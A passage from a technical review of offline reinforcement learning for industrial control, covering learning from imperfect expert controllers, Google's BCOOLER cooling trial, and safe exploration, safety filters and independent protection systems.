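A bad expert needn't lead to a bad policy if its log contains enough variation. With MOOSE, the bad expert's varied log produced a better policy than the mediocre expert's uniform log (−71 against −83). With WSBC, a second model-based method from the same group, the two logs produced almost equal results (−70 and −71). MOOSE scored −64 when it learned from entirely random actions.

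The best results nonetheless came from the optimised expert, and MOOSE did slightly worse as its log became more random. These scores measure the finished policies, not the accuracy of the models, so they don't contradict the tank example. MOOSE keeps its policy near the logged behaviour, which helps when that behaviour is already excellent. Although the optimised expert behaves uniformly, finding it required varied data, because a genetic algorithm tested the candidates in models trained on heavily explored logs.

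Staying near the logged data hurts performance when the expert is bad and uniform. In that case MOOSE scored −311, while WSBC, which limits how far the policy's parameters can move from those of a clone, scored −134. MOPO, the penalty method from the fifth section, did best with −124. Swazinna and colleagues note that this expert is much worse than random actions, so almost any departure from it helps.

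CQL, the model-free method that lowers the values of unfamiliar actions, depended far more on the expert's quality. It scored about −61 on every log from the optimised expert, but between −272 and −327 on the bad expert's logs, however varied they were. Other model-free methods did better, reaching about −90 on the bad expert's most varied log. This supports learning the plant's response when the expert is poor, but a dynamics model wasn't enough by itself. MOReL, which had beaten MOPO on simulated robots, scored around −327 on 13 of the 16 logs. Its ensemble couldn't distinguish random noise from a lack of data, so rollouts continued for hundreds of steps and the policy drove the controls to the edge of their range.

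Several things make these results less conclusive for real plants. Siemens designed both the benchmark and the two best methods. WSBC scored −243 on one mediocre log but −69 and −63 on the logs with slightly less and slightly more random action, so even a good method can fail without an obvious reason. No plant manager would accept random actions in 80% of steps, so the columns for 0% and 20% are closest to practice, and in those columns the expert's quality still mattered a great deal.

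An engineer who doesn't know how good the expert is can decide after training how closely the policy should follow it. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested a method for this, called LION, on the same logs. LION lets the engineer start near the expert's behaviour and move away gradually.

### Cautious logs and the pull of the expert

The NeoRL benchmarks resemble the logs of a well-run plant more closely. *NeoRL* (2021) compares offline methods with the deterministic policy behind the data, which corresponds to the controller a plant would keep if it didn't adopt a new policy. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) describes the NeoRL data as narrow and limited because they come from conservative policies of low, medium and high quality.

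A newer version, NeoRL2, has tasks modelled on industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare, with long delays and outside disturbances. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) presents a method, ACPO, that did best on four of NeoRL2's seven data sets and had the highest total score. TD3+BC, a simple model-free algorithm with the same cloning term as the server-room policy, came second, ahead of RAMBO and MOBILE, which both use learned dynamics models. On the Industrial Benchmark, however, the best model-based methods had beaten TD3+BC. The advantage of a dynamics model therefore depends on the plant and the data, and a method that stays close to the expert may work better for a plant with long delays and a short log of cautious operation.

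ACPO adjusts this closeness during training. Its ideal policy chooses action a with a probability proportional to

exp(Q(s, a)/α) × β(a|s)^(λ/α),

where β is the expert's policy, α sets how strongly differences in value count, and λ sets the pull towards the expert. Suppose the expert chooses action A 90% of the time and B 10%, and B's value is higher by α. With λ = 0, the expert's habits no longer matter among the actions it sometimes takes, and the new policy chooses B 73% of the time. With λ = α, it chooses B 23% of the time, and with λ = 3α less than 1%. The algorithm raises λ whenever the policy's actions become too improbable under the expert's policy. The engineer still has to decide how improbable is too improbable, and a mediocre expert calls for a looser limit than a good one.

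### Trying to beat the best start-up on record

Start-ups and product changeovers are promising cases for learning from mediocre experts, because operators carry them out in different ways and with varying success. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) presents a method for learning from logs of these operations without a dynamics model. It aims to outperform the best logged run, at a time when many experienced operators are retiring.

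HOFLON first learns a function Q that predicts, for each logged state and action, the total discounted reward over the rest of the run. It also trains an autoencoder, whose reconstruction error φ is large for unfamiliar combinations of state and action. On the plant, a solver then picks the action that maximises

Q(s, a) − λ₁φ(s, a) − λ₂‖a − a_prev‖².

The second term keeps the controller near the logged behaviour, and the third discourages sudden changes from the previous action, a_prev.

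Durkin and colleagues tested this on a simulated polymerisation reactor that could overheat uncontrollably. Their data covered 100 start-ups of 100 hours each, with a control decision every half hour. Simple feedback loops with randomly chosen gains controlled the reactor, so some start-ups settled quickly and others were slow or oscillated. This gave the data the kind of variation that lets a model learn how the plant responds.

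| Controller | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loops with random gains | 10,135 | 1,561 |
| IQL, a standard offline method | 10,583 | 86 |
| HOFLON | 13,044 | 139 |

HOFLON scored 29% higher on average than the old controllers, and its scores were far more consistent. Durkin and colleagues also report that it exceeded the best logged run. That comparison matters more, because a plant could get near its best run just by reusing that run's controller gains. The published averages aren't enough to confirm the claim. HOFLON's score is 1.9 standard deviations above the old controllers' average, and if their rewards were normally distributed, the best of 100 runs would be about 2.5 standard deviations above it, a reward of roughly 14,000. The claim could still be true if the old controllers' rewards cluster near an upper limit.

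In a second simulation, of a paper machine changing from light to heavy paper, HOFLON controlled ash and moisture better than the old control loops did, but it controlled the paper's weight slightly worse. Neither test involved a real plant.

The way HOFLON learns Q also limits its ability to stitch, because each prediction includes whatever the old controller did later in the same run. In the boiler example, A's first stage would get a poor value because A wasted time in the second, so HOFLON would choose B's slower first stage. A dynamics model keeps the two stages separate and could find the four-hour start-up. HOFLON's discount factor reduces this problem in the reactor, since rewards more than about three hours away count for less than half.

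### Consulting an imperfect expert during learning

If the expert controller is still running, a learner can query it for its action in any new state. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) compares five ways of using these actions. All five learn online, by trial and error for a million steps in a simulator, so the comparison shows how an expert's flaws affect learning but not how to avoid trial and error.

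A *residual policy* adds a limited correction to the expert's action. IBRL takes whichever of the expert's and learner's actions has the higher estimated value, and EDGE makes the same choice partly at random. Of the other two methods, one switches from the expert to the learner partway through each run, and does so earlier as training goes on. The other switches only once, after an initial period of training.

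| Learner | Aircraft | Water tanks | Glass furnace | Running robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expert | −6,099 | 243.1 | 5,406 | 667 |
| Residual policy | 3,211 | 250.4 | 5,424 | 739 |
| IBRL | 9,536 | 239.4 | 5,413 | 814 |
| EDGE | 9,409 | 242.7 | 5,416 | 751 |
| Handover in each run | 9,291 | 239.0 | 5,405 | 818 |
| Single handover | 9,651 | 237.2 | 5,409 | 774 |

The experts for the aircraft and the robot were weak, but they helped every learner. The aircraft can crash, and without an expert the learner never scored above zero. A flawed controller that mostly keeps the aircraft in the air provides data that random practice doesn't.

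Of the guided methods, residual policies did worst with these weak experts and best with the two better ones. Both results follow from the limit on how much a residual policy can change the expert's action. If the expert's action is 0.8, the right action is −0.5 and the correction can't exceed 0.5, the learner can't go below 0.3. With a good expert, a small correction is enough, and the learner performs about as well as the expert from the first step.

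IBRL has a different weakness. When the expert's action looks better, IBRL doesn't try the learner's own action, so a wrong estimate of that action's value stays wrong. On the water tanks, this made IBRL perform slightly worse than a learner with no expert.

The single handover most resembles learning from a log, because the expert fills the learner's memory with data and then stops helping. It scored best on the aircraft, but when Berthelot and colleagues detuned the expert during training, the handover's score fell to −6,590, below that of the learner with no expert. EDGE, which kept using the expert, fell to −4,745. A log from a badly tuned controller can therefore be worse than no log if the learner relies on it too heavily.

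Berthelot and colleagues advise using the expert directly when it is already strong, because they say no guided method beat it on the tanks or the furnace. This conflicts with their own results, in which the residual policy scored 250 on the tanks and 5,424 on the furnace, while the expert's scores, inferred from the same results, were about 240 and 4,300. Expert guidance did, however, add very little to what plain reinforcement learning achieved on these two tasks.

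Restricting the states in which the learner may act can matter more than how it uses the expert. *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller* (Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher, 2023) replaced the PID control of one valve in the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant, during a partial loss of feed. The PID controller's average reward was −14,942. A residual policy that was always active scored −21,845, and a clone of the PID controller scored −17,577. The PID controller was hard to beat in normal operation, so the best version used a statistical model to recognise abnormal states and added its correction only there. It scored −14,274, which is 4.5% better than the PID controller.

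### When copying or retuning is enough

An improvement of 4.5% may not justify the work of validating and maintaining a learned controller. If the expert is already within a few percent of the best possible performance, an offline method's errors can easily cancel out any gain.

Copying is then a more serious option than its reputation suggests. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained policies with ten algorithms on 114 data sets. No algorithm was best overall. Behaviour cloning often ranks near the bottom of published comparisons, but it was much more competitive after careful tuning. However, the tuning relied on simulator scores, as it did for the pessimistic methods in the fifth section.

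Cloning makes the most sense for human operators, whose skill is lost when they leave, or for a plant that switches between several good controllers. In *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) aim to learn one controller from the logs of many operating modes. They assume that each mode already has an optimal or nearly optimal expert, so their goal is to match it.

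If some operators are better than others, engineers can clone only the best runs, a common baseline that Omi and colleagues also tested. On a plant, they should compare runs under similar conditions, because otherwise the "best" shifts may be those with soft ore or cool weather.

Retuning the expert often takes even less work. In the fourth section, the tank's controller had a gain of 0.4, which gives a typical deviation of 1.40°C when the noise is 1°C. The best gain, 1.8, would reduce this to 1.00°C, but a rough adjustment to 1.2 gives 1.05°C, nearly 90% of the possible improvement. The engineer needs only an approximate value for the heater's effect, which a short test with small random changes can provide. Every operator will also still understand the controller.

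Retuning can't help much when the expert's rule has the wrong form. According to *Batch Reinforcement Learning on the Industrial Benchmark* (2017), the simulator's optimal policy never settles at a fixed operating point. The mediocre expert would hold the controls steady at any setpoint, so no choice of setpoint would make it optimal.

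## How can the policy go into service and gather new data safely?

A policy that learned from an expert controller's logs has been tested only on old records or in a model fitted to them. Engineers therefore put it into service in stages. They first compare its proposed actions with held-out logs, then show the proposals to operators as advice. Next they let the policy control a few pieces of equipment, and later more, while the expert controller stays ready to take over. Each stage adds some risk but also produces data that the old logs could not contain.

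### From held-out logs to partial control

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how well a new policy would perform from data that a different policy produced. The most direct method gives each logged run a weight,

w = Πₜ π(aₜ|hₜ) / μ(aₜ|hₜ),

and averages the weighted rewards. Here μ is the probability that the expert would take the logged action after the recorded history h, and π is the same probability for the new policy. Runs that look like the new policy's work count for more.

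The method quickly becomes unreliable when the two policies differ. Suppose an operator chooses a low fan speed 10% of the time, and the new policy always chooses it. Over three decisions, one logged run in 1,000 matches the new policy, and it gets a weight of 1,000. Over ten decisions, one run in ten billion matches. If the expert is a fixed rule that never chooses the low speed, no run matches, and the log can't provide an estimate.

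*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* adds that such an estimate has a causal meaning only under further assumptions. One is that the recorded history accounts for everything that influenced both the actions and the outcomes. This assumption fails when operators react to a sound that no sensor picks up.

Engineers can instead score the policy in a learned model, but model exploitation can inflate that score. Held-out logs are therefore more useful for rejecting a policy than for approving one. Engineers can use them to find proposed actions that break a limit, change abruptly between steps or differ greatly from what the expert did in the same state.

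At the advice stage, operators see the policy's proposals and decide whether to follow them, as they did in DeepThermal's power-station tests. This protects the plant, but the results then depend on the operators' decisions as much as on the policy. Partial control removes the human check and limits the damage by letting the policy run only part of the equipment. In the Chinese server rooms, the policy controlled four cooling units at first and all of them later.

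### Google's trial in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes what the later stages involve in practice. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind worked with Trane, which supplies building management systems. The two sites were a plant that cools several buildings on a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At sites like these, chillers cool the water that circulates through the buildings, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. The expert controller was a "sequence of operations", a set of hand-written rules that switches equipment on and off and chooses setpoints.

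The learned controller, BCOOLER, chose up to 12 settings every five minutes, such as the chillers' water temperatures and the number of pumps. It used ten neural networks of the same design. Each network took 50 sensor readings and a possible action, and predicted the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. It also predicted the highest or lowest value that each of 24 restricted readings would reach in that time. The networks served as a short-range model of how the plant responds, though BCOOLER ran no rollouts.

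The rules had produced less than a year of data, and because the rules were deterministic, many settings never changed. The networks fitted these data well without using the actions. When the engineers changed a setting in the input, the prediction often stayed the same.

Luo and colleagues caught this with tests modelled on programmers' unit tests. They took a logged situation, changed one action and compared the change in the prediction with the change they expected from cooling experts' knowledge and the historical data. For example, running two chillers instead of one wastes energy at a load of 200 tons (about 700 kilowatts of cooling) but saves energy at 800 tons. They combined tests of a few dozen such relationships into a single score, which became the main criterion for deploying a new model. Choosing the inputs by hand improved this score but sometimes increased the prediction error,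 which the engineers accepted.

The networks still could not learn some effects, such as how the number of condenser-water pumps changed energy use, even though these pumps need a lot of power. The engineers therefore discarded the rules' data and trained only on BCOOLER's own, although the rules had supplied about ten times as much. This is strong evidence that logs from a fixed rule can be a poor basis for a plant model. BCOOLER added only about 300 records a day, and the building managers expected it to match the rules within a few weeks.

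To choose an action, BCOOLER generated about 100,000 candidates that satisfied 59 fixed rules about permissible settings. It then removed every candidate for which

predicted reading + standard deviation of the ten predictions > limit.

Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F. A candidate with a predicted maximum of 44.5°F and a standard deviation of 0.3°F is kept, because the sum is 44.8°F. One with a lower prediction of 44.2°F but a standard deviation of 1.0°F is rejected, because the sum is 45.2°F.

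In 95% of decisions, BCOOLER took the remaining action with the lowest sum of predicted energy use and its standard deviation. In the other 5%, or about 14 decisions a day, it subtracted the standard deviation instead and chose at random, favoring low scores. For example, in normal operation it would prefer an action with a predicted power of 500 ± 10 kilowatts to one with 495 ± 30 (510 against 525), but during exploration it would be more likely to choose the second (490 against 465). Exploration therefore favored actions whose energy use was uncertain, but uncertainty about a limit always counted against an action.

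The rule-based controller ran the plant by default. BCOOLER's recommendations took effect only after an operator turned a switch, and the building management system applied its own safety checks to them. Control returned to the rules automatically if a reading broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or if BCOOLER produced no action. Google and Trane could also end its control at any time. After any such return, a person had to turn the switch again. Automatic return with a manual restart is a sensible design, because a fault that triggers one return will probably recur until someone finds the cause.

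The trial lasted three months at each site, and the two controllers alternated daily. The analysis left out the two hours after each change and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the rules at one site and 13% less at the other, and it kept to the limits about as well. Because the controllers alternated daily, this is better evidence than the before-and-after comparisons from the Chinese power stations and server rooms.

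The trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, so the savings may not hold for a whole year. They were smaller in hot weather and at high loads, when the equipment runs near capacity and there is less to optimise. But Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, so an average plant might have more to gain. The savings also grew during the trial, and Luo and colleagues suggest that more data, software fixes and cooler autumn weather may have contributed.

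Much of the work went into describing the limits. Building managers could easily judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance. Some of the rules they wrote conflicted and left no permitted action. Others forbade things the old controller did regularly, which the engineers discovered when they compared the two controllers' decisions.

Sensors also drifted, got stuck at one value or reported in the wrong units. BCOOLER learned to work around one miscalibration, in which a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor. It set the chiller to 47°F to get 45°F at the main sensor. This saves energy if the main sensor is right, but if that sensor is faulty, the water is too warm and no alarm goes off.

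A chiller is not allowed to switch on and off more than once in two hours, so a 15-minute prediction was too short for deciding how many chillers to run. The engineers used a hand-written rule for that decision instead. They could not measure how much this or any other remedy helped, because each comparison would have taken weeks on the plant.

### Learning from the policy's own mistakes

BCOOLER improved once it had data from its own operation. In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell explain why such data matter even when the expert's log is good. Suppose an engineer fits a model once, to a fixed log, and derives a policy π from it. For any other policy π′,

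cost(π) ≤ cost(π′) + e + ½(C_π + C_π′)Kε.

Here e is how far π falls short of π′ in the model, ε is the model's average error on the log, and K converts that error into total cost. C_π and C_π′ are the coverage ratios from the previous section, which are large when a policy often does things that are rare in the log.

C_π′ is unavoidable, because nobody can guarantee matching a policy whose behaviour the log barely contains. C_π is the problem, because the engineer doesn't know in advance which states the new policy will reach. If costs lie between 0 and 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, K is 9,900. With an ε of 0.001, a C_π′ of 2 and a C_π of 1,000, the last term is about 5,000, far above the maximum possible total cost of 100.

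Ross and Bagnell remove C_π by collecting data in rounds. In each round, half of the new transitions come from an exploration source, such as the expert controller, and half from the current policy. The algorithm refits the model to everything recorded so far and derives the next policy. After many rounds, the bound becomes

cost ≤ cost(π′) + e + C_π′Kε,

where e and ε are now averages over the rounds. In the example, the last term falls to about 20. If the model is wrong about the states that the new policy visits, the error now appears in the training data, where the next fit can correct it.

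The equal split matters because no simple model fits a real plant everywhere. If the expert's data shrink to a small part of the total, the model will fit them less accurately in order to fit the learner's states better, and the learner can get stuck in mediocre behaviour. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which uses the expert only at the start, got stuck this way on a simulated helicopter. The mixed method kept improving and eventually beat the expert controller at hovering. It also worked with every source of exploration data that Ross and Bagnell tried, while a single fit to a fixed log succeeded with only one source in each hovering test.

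The guarantee assumes that some available model fits the combined data well and that the algorithm finds nearly the best policy in each model. If the method fails despite good optimisation, the engineer learns that a better class of models is needed. But the bound covers the average cost over all rounds, so a few early policies can still do very badly, which is harmless in a helicopter simulator.

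Google alternated days between BCOOLER and the rule-based controller, which happened to produce roughly the mixture of data that the theorem requires, but Luo and colleagues trained only on the data from BCOOLER's days. The theorem is about prediction accuracy, and their networks could predict the data from the rule-based controller's days well without learning what effect the pumps had.

Daily retraining is often impractical, for instance where every new policy needs a review. In *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024) instead repeat offline training after each deployment. They fit a model to the log, train ten policies in that model, run each policy on the system for 200 steps without further learning, add the results to the log and start again.

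Nine of the ten policies earn a bonus for visiting different states from each other. The bonus depends on the two most similar policies, so one outlier can't earn it for the whole group. The tenth policy optimizes for reward and safety alone, and only its cost counts.

Najib and colleagues tested two safety mechanisms on the Industrial Benchmark, the Siemens simulator from the previous section. One calculates which actions will keep three variables between fixed bounds. This requires knowing exactly how the actions change those variables. The other penalises actions that are improbable under a model of the logged behaviour. The table shows the cost after each round, where lower is better:

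| Starting data and safety mechanism | Bonus | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions, fixed bounds | no | 216.5 | 203.5 | 194.0 | 189.2 | 188.9 |
| Random actions, fixed bounds | yes | 216.5 | 204.3 | 190.6 | 186.5 | 182.7 |
| Mediocre controller, penalty | no | 234.0 | 199.8 | 197.4 | 196.8 | – |
| Mediocre controller, penalty | yes | 234.0 | 198.7 | 197.0 | 194.0 | – |

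With the mediocre controller's data, which included 33% random actions, nearly 90% of the improvement came in the first round. Later rounds helped more when the first log was small and purely random. The bonus had a modest effect, and even its largest advantage, 6.2 points, could be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 5.

The penalty for improbable actions also weakens automatically as the ten policies add varied behaviour to the log, because more actions then count as familiar. A familiar action can still be harmful, since the log also includes actions that overheated the plant. Engineers who use this method should check each round's results for near misses before they let the permitted range grow.

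### Widening the range around a safe controller

Some methods rely partly on the existing controller to show that operation is safe. They often use a *Gaussian process*, a model that gives each prediction an error range that widens with distance from the recorded data.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that starts with a controller that works in a small region and expands that region step by step. The method tests each region with a *Lyapunov function*, which measures distance from the target, like height in a valley. If every state in the region moves downhill at the next step, even in the worst case within the error range, the plant can't leave the region and will return to the target.

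The heated tank from the fourth section shows how the region grows. Without noise, its controller reduces a deviation x to 0.7x at each step. Suppose the log covers deviations of up to 2°C, where the model is practically exact, and the possible error grows by half a degree for every degree beyond that. The deviation is sure to shrink as long as

0.7x + 0.5(x − 2) < x,

which holds up to 5°C. If the tank then operates at up to 4°C and the new data make the model exact there, the same calculation gives 10°C.

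Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the calculated region always lies inside the true one. The proof assumes a plant without random disturbances, a suitable Lyapunov function, an error range that contains the plant's true behaviour, and known limits on how sharply the plant's response can change. The half degree in the example is one such limit, and an abrupt change in the plant's behaviour would violate it.

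In this theorem, "safe" means only that the plant will return to its target. The engineer has to add other limits separately. In the earlier example, something broke at 7°C, so a trusted region of 10°C would be too wide. The method also checks each state on a grid. Berkenkamp and colleagues used it to keep a simulated pendulum from falling over, but a server room with 80 readings and ten grid points for each would have 10⁸⁰ states to check.

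In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) avoid the grid by checking at each step whether a cautious policy could still take over. Their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking the new action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over immediately. Ignoring discounting, with a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, an action with an estimated future cost of 5 is allowed, but one with an estimate of 7 is not.

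SOOPER trains its policy in a learned model, where a rollout ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to take over. The learner then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would collect, which encourages it to find better behaviour that doesn't trigger a takeover. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected total cost stays within the budget in every training run. They tested the algorithm in simulation and on real hardware.

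An expert controller seems a natural choice for the cautious policy, but it must keep within the budget under every model that fits the prior knowledge. The method also assumes that the noise is well behaved and that the engineer knows limits on how complicated and how abrupt the dynamics are. The budget applies to an expected total, so it suits wear or discomfort better than a pressure that must never exceed its limit.

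*Safe Optimal Control of Dynamic Systems* (Candelieri, Ponti and colleagues, 2023) studies the case closest to a plant with years of cautious operation. The researchers fit one Gaussian process to the safety constraint and another to performance, both from data recorded under a safe, expert-designed policy. The new policy then optimises performance subject to the modelled constraint. They accept a "reasonable and quantifiable risk" in exchange for efficiency. On two real-life systems, performance improved without a significant loss of safety. This support is empirical, and how far it applies to another plant depends on whether the models' error ranges are right there too.

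*Conformal prediction* sets the error range from a model's actual mistakes, whatever type of model it is. To cover 98% of cases with 100 recorded errors, one takes the 99th smallest error as the margin. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, add such a margin S to a safety rule,

h(next state) ≥ 0.3 h(present state) + S,

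where h is the distance to the limit. If the tank is 5°C too warm and the limit is 7°C, h is 2. With an S of 0.3, the next predicted distance must be at least 0.9, so the predicted deviation may not exceed 6.1°C. The algorithm makes the smallest change to the planned action that satisfies the rule.

In 100 simulated experiments with a pole balanced on a cart, the system stayed within its limits throughout training 100% of the time with both the rule and the error margin, 19% with the rule alone and 0% without the rule. For a simulated quadrotor, the figures were 98%, 0% and 0%.

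The theorem is weaker than these results. It limits the chance of failure at a single step to 2%. If failures were independent, that would allow at least one failure in 64% of 50-step runs. Ordinary conformal prediction also assumes that future errors resemble past ones, which a changing policy makes unlikely. Zhou and colleagues therefore adjust the margin as new errors come in, but the adjustment comes only after an unexpected error has happened. Their method starts from an approximate physical model and doesn't need a safe controller.

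*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a safe policy to calculate how far a new policy may depart from it before the risk exceeds a level the user has chosen. The guarantee holds for a finite amount of data and doesn't require the right type of model, though the loss must have an upper limit. The experiments include question answering and biomolecular engineering, so the method still needs a test on equipment where one action affects the next.

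### Filters and independent protection

A safety filter stands between the policy and the plant, and changes or blocks actions that look dangerous. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* presents one for the simulated polymerisation reactor from the third section. A network learns from the offline data to predict a cost c for each state and action, and the filter moves the policy's action a small step downhill:

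a ← a − η ∂c/∂a.

If the cost is (a − 2)² and the policy proposes a = 5, the slope is 6, so a step size η of 0.25 moves the action to 5 − 0.25 × 6 = 3.5. The network's design makes the cost convex in the action, so the correction cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

The filter raised a behaviour-cloning policy's average score over three tasks from 39.5 to 71.3, on a scale where 0 is the worst logged run and 100 is the best. A stronger offline policy's score barely changed (92.0 to 92.3), but its worst start-up improved from 72.7 to 81.1. The penalty in these tests was the distance from the setpoints, so the filter mainly improved tracking. It had no explicit temperature limit, and too large a step could cause overshoot and instability.

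The same experiments give a reason to be cautious about learned filters, because the network that predicted the cost better gave worse control. An ordinary network explained 99% of the variance in cost, compared with 73% for the bowl-shaped one, and the two often disagreed about whether the coolant should be warmer or cooler.

If the filter uses the same model as the policy, it can approve the mistakes it should catch. For example, if the tank is 5°C too warm and the tank model has the wrong sign, x′ = 0.5x − 0.5u, the policy turns the heater up by 5 units because the model predicts that this will remove the deviation. The filter makes the same prediction and allows the action. The real tank follows x′ = 0.9x + 0.5u and ends up 7°C too warm, where something breaks. The filter would also block the correct response when the tank is 6°C too warm. Turning the heater down by 10.8 units would bring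 the real tank back to its target, but the model predicts that the tank would end up 8.4°C too warm.

A second network trained on the same log would probably have the same error, like the ensembles in the fifth section. The filter therefore needs information from another source, such as a heat balance, a deliberate test of the heater, or a fixed limit on a measured temperature.

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) uses a separate controller based on a physical model. This controller takes over when the system reaches the edge of an inner zone, well before the real safety limit, because sensors, computers and motors need time to react. Once the system is back inside the zone, the learner regains control and also trains on what the other controller did. BCOOLER gave up control only after a reading had gone too far past its limit, which is tolerable for the water temperature in an office building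 but not for a reactor that can run away.

The handover is safe only if the backup controller can recover the plant from any state the learner leaves it in. An expert controller that has run for a long time without trouble may never have encountered such a state. Engineers therefore can't rely on its logs and have to test the recovery in a simulator or with small, deliberate excursions from normal operation.

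In the process industries, the last line of defence is a separate safety system that brings the plant to a safe state, for instance by closing a fuel valve. The international standard IEC 61511 requires this system to be separate enough from the ordinary control system that a fault in the controls doesn't compromise the protection. It also defines four levels of protection by how rarely the safety system fails when needed. At the second level, the average probability of failure must be below 1 in 100. An ordinary control system that doesn't meet the standard can count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk.

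A learned policy and its filter would normally belong to the control system, whatever they are called. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a filter fails in fewer than 1 in 100 emergencies would take about 300 emergencies without a filter failure, which is more than any plant should have.

A separate thermostat that cuts the heater's power at 6°C would stop the wrong-sign policy without predicting anything. But the new policy can affect how much protection the plant needs. Suppose the safety system fails once in 100 demands. If the old controller caused one demand every ten years, an accident would happen about once in 1,000 years. A policy that saves energy by running closer to the limit might cause one demand a year, and accidents would then happen about once in 100 years with the same safety system.
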